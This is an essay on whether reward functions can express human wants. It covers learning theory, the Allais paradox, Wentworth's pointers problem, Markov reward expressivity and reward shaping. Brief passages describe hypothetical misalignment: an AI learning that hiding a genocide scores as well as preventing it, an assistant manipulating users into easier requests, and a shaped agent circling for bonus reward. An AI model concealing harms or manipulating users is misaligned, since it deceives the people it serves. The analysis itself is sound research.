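Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the reward expected from state s onwards, and δ is the error, which the system adds to V(s). A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, a reward of 1. If it expected nothing, δ is 1 at the cheese, and V(sound) rises from 0 to 1. The next time, δ is 1 at the sound and 0 at the cheese, because the mouse now expects the cheese after the sound. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkeys that had to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. At first the monkeys' dopamine systems responded when the juice arrived, but after practice they responded to the light.

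Schroeder and Arpaly identify desires with whatever makes the cheese worth 1, while Pober identifies them with the expectation. Suppose Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder and Arpaly's theory implies that she wanted them all along. Now suppose Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he finds it too sweet when he eats it. Their theory implies that he didn't want it. Schroeder and Arpaly could say that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs do. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge came to want frogs' legs after trying them. He also argues that desires must be active before the thing arrives, since they lead people to go and get it, and only the expectation is active by then.

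Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober denies that this rules out desires that are also predictions. If he is right, part of the gap reopens. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies r, while the agent learns V from experience. A reward function would then correspond to what people turn out to find rewarding, rather than to what they want beforehand. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post, similarly separates an agent with desires from "a little demon" that manipulates them.

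A person's own reward function may also be a poor guide to what the person wants from a machine. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin takes a person's reward function to be an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purposes of learning. These include food and some kinds of social contact, but not books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. The reward function would therefore leave out someone's desire for a good novel. Butlin adds that people seem to have several learning systems, which might use different reward functions. The alternative is to count acquired goals as rewards, but de Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because the learning that produces those goals needs a target of its own.

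### Choices, mistakes and better-informed selves

People's choices vary with things that hardly seem to matter, so a designer can't easily avoid these disputes by taking "what I really want" to mean whatever the person would choose. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students were offered a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students were given the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups were deciding whether to take home a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

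At a price of $5, someone with the median value would take the money in the first group, where the median was $3.12, and keep the mug in the second, where it was $7.12. A reward function could reproduce both choices if its state recorded whether the person had already been given the mug. But people who say "really" usually mean to exclude accidents like already having the mug, and the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

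In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of a person's good based on better-informed choices rather than actual ones. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, not what he would want for himself. The distinction matters because a fully informed man has no use for a map but would want his lost counterpart to have one.

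The wishes of Lonnie-Plus are the right sort of thing for a reward function to match, if they form a definite ranking. David Sobel argued in 1994 that for whole lives they may not. To compare lives fairly, an informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life society offers. Nobody can experience that life as it is while remembering many others. The informed self could live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it isn't clear why the reaction of someone in that extraordinary state should settle what the original person wants, or that it would be the same if the memories came back in another order. Sobel's objection has much less force against milk and clear fluids. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent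 extrapolated volition" applies a similar idealisation to humanity as a whole.)

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor uses the answers to fit a psychological model that includes the patient's tendencies to misjudge probabilities and to give losses extra weight, then sets those tendencies to zero and acts on the preferences that remain.

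The Allais paradox shows how much such a correction has to assume. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. They also prefer a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000 to a 0.11 chance of $500,000. Let a be the utility of $500,000 and b the utility of $2,500,000, and let winning nothing have utility 0. The first preference requires a > 0.1b + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.1b. The second requires 0.1b > 0.11a. No values of a and b satisfy both, so no reward that depends only on the prize has an expected value that ranks the options as these people do. Expected utility theory implies that they must give up one of the two preferences, but it doesn't determine which one.

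Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea by imagining a cafeteria where Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and with all published information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front and can take it without making an error in reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would be inventing a preference that Joe never had.

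They allow that some choices are mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, people who pick the more expensive tariff presumably wanted the cheaper one. In a second article, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the economists' approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the psychological fiction of an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to the process of reasoning. But Joe's attitudes could fit together whether he ranks cake above fruit or fruit above cake, so coherence alone need not identify one true preference. A designer who rewards a robot for bringing Joe fruit may be making the decision for him.

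### What wants are about

Even perfectly consistent preferences can be hard to capture in a reward function, because people care about things they do not observe directly. John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. These things are latent variables, which a person infers with a model of the world. People also care about the actual state of such things, even when they will never learn it, as with the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

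In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Suppose the person would take 10 points off any world that contains a genocide.

| World | Genocide? | Mass graves in the pictures? | Score from the pictures | Score if the person knew the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | Yes | −10 | −10 |
| C | Yes | No | 0 | −10 |

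A reward function that subtracts 10 for pictures of mass graves matches every score the person gave. The person actually wants a function that subtracts 10 for genocide, but that function doesn't match the score they gave world C. An AI that treats the scores as correct will learn that hiding a genocide is as good as preventing it.

The AI could describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those instead. But people cannot foresee all the effects of an action, and their model of the world may be unable to represent the action. Wentworth gives the example of how genetic engineering would have looked to premodern thinkers.

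Beyond the person's lack of information, Wentworth has a deeper worry that the variables in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world. A person may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies or frustrates this want. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to ask whether values defined inside a person's model are satisfied in the world outside, which is different from Turner's type error. An AI that uses the person's model inherits its mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the person's wants may no longer refer to anything in that model.

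Physical tic-tac-toe is an easy case. "X has won" is a latent variable for anyone watching through a camera, but it refers to marks on a board that another observer could learn to recognise. Wentworth thinks "tree" is similar, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. A reward function R(s, a, s′) can match wants like these if s includes the board or the trees and not just the camera's image of them.

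In a comment on the post, Demski, whose earlier writing gave the problem its name, agreed with the diagnosis but doubted that anyone should impose a general solution from outside. People sometimes discover that something they valued doesn't exist. Demski wants an AI to learn which ways of handling such discoveries they would endorse, and to treat this as part of what they want. His proposal gives the AI a way to deal with ghosts, but it requires information about the person that the original want doesn't contain.

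### Whether preferences should be the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making an AI satisfy someone's preferences, even when those preferences are clear. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct these rankings from reasons and from values such as health, humour or honesty, so an AI that learns only the rankings has little basis for judging a new kind of option. In the paper's model of a decision, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another, and then acts. A single number can record at most the result of the weighing.

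Sometimes a person weighs two options and finds that neither is better and that they are not equally good either. For example, they may have to choose between risking poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom. Assigning a number to each option cannot represent this judgment, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Preferences also change. If someone changes their mind after learning a fact, an AI can aim at the informed preference, as Railton would. But preferences can also drift, or change when people take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and then the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one.

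One possible fix is a reward function R(s, c) that depends on a context c, such as the user's current instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this gives an assistant a reason to manipulate the context. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 a day for easy requests and 0.4 a day for hard ones. If it maximises total reward, it can get more by talking its user out of making hard requests.

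They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not pretend to know which country is better. It helps the person make an informed choice, and it may refuse to harm others. They think training from human feedback already works somewhat like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge which one follows the instructions better, not which one they would like for themselves. They also concede that a reward function's single number can be adequate when people buy groceries, plan a trip or do mathematics homework, since people are usually willing to trade one value off against another in these tasks. This is close to the "minimalist" aim described in Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which is to tie AI to some plausible schema of human value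 and avoid unsafe outcomes.

A defender of preferences can reply that most people want an assistant that doesn't manipulate them and leaves them room to change their minds. Preferences can include these wants if they apply to whole histories and not just to results. Standards for assistants also rank behaviour, since some answers meet them better than others. A reward function can therefore match or miss a standard much as it can a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the people affected to agree on the standards, which presumably depends in part on what those people prefer. But I find nothing in this reply that supplies a ranking where a person has none.

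 It leaves the choice between the two countries where it was.

### What a reward function could match

A reward function can match a want only if the want determines at least how good different outcomes are relative to one another. Accounts of what someone really wants differ in whether they provide this comparison.

| What "what I really want" refers to | Could a reward function match it? |
|---|---|
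| A disposition to act | Yes, where choices are consistent, but it would match tics too and could miss wants that no action affects |
| A disposition to feel pleasure | Yes, but it would reward appearances |
| A judgement of goodness | Yes, if the judgements come as consistent comparisons |
| What drives the person's own learning (Schroeder) | Yes, and more directly than on any other account |
| What the person's reward system expects to be rewarding (Pober) | Not directly, because the counterpart is a learned prediction of reward |
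| What a better-informed self would want | Yes for milk and clear fluids, but perhaps not for whole lives |
| A true preference beneath mistakes | Yes for the cheaper of two identical tariffs, but not for Joe's cake and fruit if he has no such preference |
| Things in the person's model of the world | Yes, once it is clear what they correspond to, but not if they correspond to nothing |
| The standards of a role | Yes in narrow tasks, but the match is with the standard and not with one person's want |

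## When a reward function expresses a preference ordering

If a person's wants do rank the options, whether some reward function ranks them the same way is a mathematical question. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob will maximise the expected return of whatever reward function Alice writes. The paper separates what a task is from how Alice can express it to Bob, and treats reward only as a means of expression. Alice can think of her task in any form she likes, and she may know far more about the environment than Bob can observe.

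### Three kinds of task

If Alice describes her task only by naming the best policy, she doesn't rank the other policies. On a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice state her task in three ways.

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward function realises it |
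|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | The set of policies she would accept | All of them have the same expected return, and every other policy has a lower one |
| An ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or as good as others | The expected returns agree with every comparison she made |
| An ordering of trajectories | The same comparisons between records of what the agent did over a fixed number of steps | The returns of those records agree with every comparison she made |

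An ordering of trajectories can express conditions on how the agent reaches a goal. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within 20. A looser standard for acceptable policies lets their returns differ as long as each one earns a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

These definitions give the most exact sense of "captures" in the literature. They apply when the environment has finitely many states and a fixed discount factor, and Alice compares policies by their expected return from the starting state. Her reward function must also be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

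Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a weaker definition, under which a reward function expresses a task if it makes one desired policy optimal. This is nearly always possible. If the desired policy prescribes one action in each state, Alice can assign a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to any other. Skalse and Abate prefer to compare whole orderings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. It therefore matters how the reward function ranks the imperfect policies that training might find instead.

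### One bell out of two

Suppose a delivery robot passes the front door of a house and then the back door. At each door it can ring the bell or stay silent, and it moves on either way. The owner wants it to ring exactly one bell and doesn't mind which. The robot's state records only which door it is at.

No Markov reward function realises this task. Let the reward at the front door be a for ringing and b for silence, and let the reward at the back door be c for ringing and d for silence. Number the actions 1 for ringing and 2 for silence, so that V₁₂ is the return for ringing at the front and staying silent at the back. The four policies have these returns:

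V₁₂ = a + γd

V₂₁ = b + γc

V₁₁ = a + γc

V₂₂ = b + γd

The first two add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the last two. Therefore:

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both wanted policies have the highest possible return, V\*, the left side is 2V\*. Neither unwanted policy can return more than V\*, so both must return exactly V\* for the two sides to be equal. Ringing both bells and ringing neither are then optimal as well. The looser standard can't be met either, because if each wanted policy had a higher return than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

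Abel and colleagues prove this for an abstract environment with two states and two actions. They compare the task to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They also show that no change to the discount factor or to how the robot moves between the two states would help.

Four policies can form 15 non-empty sets of acceptable policies. In the bell example, Markov rewards realise nine of these by the strict standard and 13 by the looser one. "Ring at least one bell" meets only the looser standard, because a reward of 1 per ring puts all three acceptable policies above silence, but no reward can also make the three equal. The two sets that fail both standards are "ring exactly one bell" and "ring both or neither".

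The owner can still get a robot that rings exactly one bell. If ringing earns 1 at the front and −1 at the back, the best policy is to ring only at the front. With γ = 0.9, that policy returns 1, ringing both bells returns 0.1, silence returns 0 and ringing only at the back returns −0.9. The optimal robot does what the owner wants, but the reward function ranks ringing only at the back last, even though the owner would accept that too. If training stops at the second-best policy, the robot rings both bells, which the owner doesn't want.

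Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as holding for any finite environment, but the 2021 proof shows only that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward realises. In an environment with a single state, for example, Alice can realise any set of acceptable actions by giving a reward of 1 only for those actions.

### Adding memory to the state

No reward function can express the bell task because the right action at the back door depends on whether the robot rang at the front, which the state doesn't record. Suppose the state also records whether the robot has already rung. The owner can then assign a reward of 0.9 for ringing at the front, 1 for ringing at the back after silence at the front, −1 for ringing at the back after ringing at the front, and 0 for silence. With γ = 0.9, ringing either bell alone gives a return of 0.9, while ringing both or neither gives 0.

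Abel and colleagues give another example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the robot may start in any cell, and the state is its position. If one of the four policies is not optimal, changing its move in a single cell can improve it, and the improved policy mixes directions. If all four are optimal, every direction is a best move in every cell, so a zigzagging policy is optimal too. Either way, some unwanted policy does at least as well as a wanted one.

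Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves this. The reward is then 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for turning. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never turns gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, and a robot that turns misses a reward each time. A grid of 100 cells now needs 500 states, because each cell can be paired with any of four last directions or, at the start, with none. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a general procedure for adding state in this way, which Bowling and colleagues credit with resolving the XOR case.

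What people want often depends on the past. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The robot can do this if it keeps a record of open requests. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) presents a method that lets a designer write such conditions in a formal logic and then constructs the smallest enlarged environment in which the reward is Markov.

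A robot that remembers everything has far more states to learn about. With four possible moves, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and the robot will never see most of them in training. Adding memory also changes the problem Abel and colleagues set, in which Alice has to accept the states she is given. She may not be able to add a sensor or a memory to somebody else's robot. Their theorem is therefore about a reward function together with a description of the state, and a want that can't be expressed using one description may be easy to express using another.

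### Finding the reward function

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. For each policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Then:

V = Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions. Once Alice knows how the environment works, she can calculate ρ for any policy, so the rewards are the only unknowns. She can then look for them using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints.

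For a set of acceptable policies, the constraints require every policy in the set to have the same return and to beat each of its unacceptable neighbours by at least ε. A neighbour is a policy that differs from it in exactly one state. The computer makes ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, the resulting rewards realise the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does. For the bells, two of the constraints are V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + ε and V₂₁ ≥ V₂₂ + ε. Adding them gives V₁₂ + V₂₁ ≥ V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε. The sums V₁₂ + V₂₁ and V₁₁ + V₂₂ are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

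The program can ignore more distant policies because any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. If the series starts from an unacceptable policy, it would have to include one of the neighbours before reaching the acceptable set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, and the constraints already put every neighbour below the acceptable policies.

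The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes Alice's description of the task. A grid of 20 cells with four possible moves in each has about 1.1 trillion policies, so nobody could write out a complete ordering of them. Alice must also know how likely each action is to lead to each state, which designers of reinforcement learning systems usually don't know.

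To see how often a task has no reward function, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the program on them. Except when they varied the environment's size, it had four states and three actions, which makes 81 policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function. The share that had one fell as the sets grew, and fell markedly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. More sets passed the looser standard than the strict one.

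These figures show that failures also occur outside specially constructed puzzles. They don't show how often a reward function would fail to capture what someone actually wants, because people rarely want an arbitrary collection of policies. Someone who accepts two routes to the shop usually accepts them for the same reason, such as their being short, and that kind of reason may be easy to express as a reward.

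In another experiment, the researchers used the program to design a reward function for the grid with the fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm soon found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Both functions reward the agent for reaching the goal and avoiding the fire, but they differ in how much caution they make worthwhile.

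### One reward function for several environments

A designer often doesn't know exactly which environment an agent will act in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

The proof uses two environments with the same two rooms, A and B, and the same two buttons. In the first environment, the green button keeps the robot where it is and the red button moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons do the opposite. The task is to press green in room A and red in room B. In the first environment, this takes the robot to room A and keeps it there, so a suitable reward is higher in room A. In the second, the same presses take the robot to room B and keep it there, so the reward must be higher in room B. A reward that depends only on which room the robot is in therefore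 cannot express the task in both environments.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each correct press, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't construct one. They do show how to look for a shared reward function by putting the constraints from all the environments into a single linear program.

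### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues wanted to know exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and from gambles over histories. On their account, someone prefers one policy to another if, from some point in time onwards, they always prefer the gamble over histories that it produces. Their theorem uses five axioms:

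1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity. If an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
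5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs only the first four. It provides a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks gambles as the person does. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when there are also a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that, for any history h that follows t:

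u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main part of the proof sets the utility of the empty history to 0 and defines r(t) as the utility of the step t alone. By the fifth axiom, the difference in utility between "t, then h" and "t, then nothing" is γ(t) times the difference between h and nothing, so u(t, then h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the equation above. Applying it repeatedly gives the familiar sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

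The bell task breaks the fifth axiom because the owner prefers silence at the back after ringing at the front, but ringing at the back after silence at the front. Under the axiom, an earlier step multiplies the difference between two futures by γ(t). This can shrink the difference, or remove it if γ(t) is 0, but cannot reverse it.

The first four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward function if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the designer can set each step's reward equal to the change in utility it brings. The reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward, therefore holds for any goal that satisfies these four axioms if rewards can depend on history, but only for goals that also satisfy the fifth if rewards must be Markov.

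Psychologists have found that people's choices violate such axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour involved in pursuing it, and their theorem assumes that people can express their goals rationally. This reply works for slips, such as choosing the more expensive of two identical electricity tariffs, but not for wants that themselves violate an axiom.

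### Options that nobody can compare

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness more directly than the other axioms. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written on whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

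Slightly improving one of two options can show that someone who can't choose between them doesn't find them equally good. In the earlier choice between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom, a person who found the two exactly equal would prefer the democracy if it came with a slightly higher income, but many people would still be unable to choose. Expected returns can't represent this kind of indecision, because when two returns are equal, any increase in one makes it the higher of the two.

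Whether a reward function can express incomplete preferences depends on the definition. Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper allows partial orderings, in which Alice leaves some pairs uncompared. A reward function realises a partial ordering if it agrees with every comparison she made, even though it also ranks the pairs she left out. Under Bowling and colleagues' definition, no reward function can express the same preferences, because they are incomplete.

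The weaker definition is reasonable if Alice doesn't care what happens in the cases she left out. But if she didn't compare the two countries because she found the choice too hard, training with a reward function that ranks them will push the agent towards one country, though nothing in her preferences justifies it.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that completeness fails in biology too. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. This is weaker evidence about what people want, because evolution doesn't have to choose between them as a person might.

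### Limits and priorities

People often want one thing subject to a limit on another. Suppose the owner of a self-driving taxi wants it to earn as much as possible while speeding for at most one minute a day on average. The careful policy earns 6 a day and never speeds. The fast policy earns 10 a day but speeds for two minutes. If a coin toss each morning decides which policy the taxi follows, it averages 8 in earnings and one minute of speeding a day. The owner therefore ranks the coin toss first, the careful policy second and the fast policy last.

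No reward function gives this order. The expected return of the coin toss is halfway between the returns of the two policies, so it can't be higher than both. Adding memory doesn't help, because the expected return is still an average. The owner's ranking violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two options can't be better than both. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that goals with limits can violate both independence and continuity. Hamidi and Deacon think many of an animal's goals, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit, have this form.

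But few owners would want the coin toss for its own sake. Someone who says "no more than a minute a day on average" may be roughly describing a trade-off between money and danger, which a penalty for each minute of speeding could express. The theorem applies only if the person means the limit literally.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as some combination of several reward functions, then a weighted sum of those functions ranks them that way too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express most other ways of combining them. For example, except in a few degenerate cases, it cannot express a rule that judges each policy by its worst score, counts how many targets it meets, or puts one goal strictly ahead of another.

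The most familiar case is strict priority. Suppose the taxi's owner wants as few accidents as possible and considers speed only to break ties. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give such orderings in *Scalar reward is not enough* as an example of what a single number cannot represent. But that depends on which policies are available. If there are finitely many policies and none chooses actions at random, a large enough penalty for accidents works. For example, if any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least 0.001 expected accidents, and speed can earn at most 10 points, a penalty of more than 10,000 points per accident will always put safety first. If policies can choose actions at random, a fast policy can be less safe than a slow one by an arbitrarily small amount, so no penalty is large enough.

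Strict priority violates continuity because it implies that no chance of an accident, however small, is worth accepting for a faster journey. But an owner who lets the taxi leave the garage has accepted some risk for the sake of the journey, so a very large penalty for accidents may describe what the owner wants better than strict priority does.

### Attitudes to risk

Someone may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble earns 5.5 on average. Economists often explain such preferences by saying that each additional unit of money is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of a sum is its square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble is worth about 1.66 on average.

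Vamplew and colleagues were replying to *Reward is enough*, in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton wrote that a scalar reward can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward usually can't do this by transforming the return. If two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then the return from one is the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, which rules out transformations such as a square root or a logarithm.

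A day with two jobs shows why, ignoring discounting. If the first job paid 4, another 5 raises the value of the day's earnings from √4 to √9, an increase of 1. If the first job paid nothing, the same 5 raises it from 0 to √5, or about 2.24. A Markov reward function has to give the second job the same reward in both cases, unless the state records what the robot has already earned. With that record, the designer can set the reward for each job to the increase in the square root, and the total will be right. Silver and colleagues' claim is therefore true only if the state includes such a record. Skalse and Abate add that a designer could sometimes do without this record in an environment that allows only certain trajectories, but would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward function might not work elsewhere.

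The Allais preferences described earlier are harder to accommodate, because they violate independence. One reply is that the description of the prizes is incomplete, since winning nothing may be worse after turning down a certain $500,000. If the state records the rejected offer, the designer can make the two preferences consistent by subtracting a penalty for regret. For instance, if $500,000 is worth 10, $2,500,000 is worth 12 and an ordinary loss is worth 0, then a loss after rejecting the certain prize must be worth less than −10.

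Such additions can make almost any preference expressible, so a designer needs some reason to think the person cares about the extra detail. If the regret is real, the new reward function better describes what the person wants. If the designer added it only to fit the person's choices, the reward function reproduces those choices without explaining what the person wanted.

### What the agent could have done

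Some instructions are about what remains possible. A robot told "Always be able to return to the start" must avoid places from which it couldn't return, though it never has to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them with a reward that depends on the state, the action, and the environment's rules of movement.

For any one environment, an ordinary reward function can rank policies the same way. If a certain door locks behind the robot, the designer can penalise going through it. In a building where the same door opens from both sides, that penalty would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the task does not actually depend on the rules of movement. Their result covers rewards that depend on actions, unlike the button example.

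This limitation matters most when the environment is unfamiliar, which is often why a designer uses reinforcement learning. The designer would have to work out every place from which the robot can't return before writing the ordinary reward function. Modal instructions may also be safer. A robot trained in a simulation that understates some dangers will probably do better if it has learned to avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger, as well as the dangerous places themselves.

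### Richer kinds of reward

Most of these results concern a reward that is a single number and depends on the current step, but goals can be represented in other ways. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways to represent goals and rate eight of them, including average reward, temporal logic and small programs that produce rewards, as more expressive than Markov reward.

Using several rewards avoids some of the limits of a single reward. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences that violate continuity and represent them with a list of rewards in order of priority. They show that optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case. The same isn't true of problems with constraints, like the taxi owner's, where the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

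Learning algorithms already exist for strict priorities, for limits, for some attitudes to risk and for some modal tasks. Skalse and Abate also sketch a general method for combining several rewards. The designer writes a smooth function U of the expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on, and the program adjusts the policy in the direction that raises U fastest. This is the policy-gradient method described earlier, with U in place of J, so it can train an agent on a goal that no single Markov reward expresses.

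Using several rewards can also leave some options unranked. If one policy counts as better than another only when it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one, then a free but poor country and a secure but unfree one are unranked, and a small rise in income doesn't change that. This represents the person's uncertainty about the two countries more faithfully than a single number could. An agent that has to move the person to one of them still needs another rule for choosing, or has to ask.

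## Equivalent reward functions and near misses

If one reward function ranks policies as a person does, infinitely many others do too. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every expected return, so the ranking stays the same. A designer can also raise some rewards and lower others without changing the ranking, if the changes fit together in the right way. If they don't, even a bonus meant to help can make the agent stop doing its task.

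### Paying for progress

Suppose a robot starts in room A, which leads to room B, which leads to a loading bay. In room A it can advance or wait, and in room B it can advance or go back. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the bay, where the episode ends, and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to the bay returns 0.9 × 10 = 9.

To help the robot learn faster, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the bay. Going straight there now returns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. But there is no penalty for moving back, so the robot can shuttle between A and B forever and collect the bonus on every second step. That returns 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + …, or about 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the bay.

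Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off again. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that is always harmless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

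F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Abel and Ho had this form in mind when they treated shaping as a change of syntax that preserves meaning. The meaning is preserved because the potentials cancel. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Every later potential cancels too, as long as the state that ends the episode has a potential of 0. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

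For the robot, let Φ be −6 in room A, −3 in room B and 0 in the bay.

| | Original reward | With a flat bonus | With a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance from A to B | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Advance from B to the bay | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Go back from B to A | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
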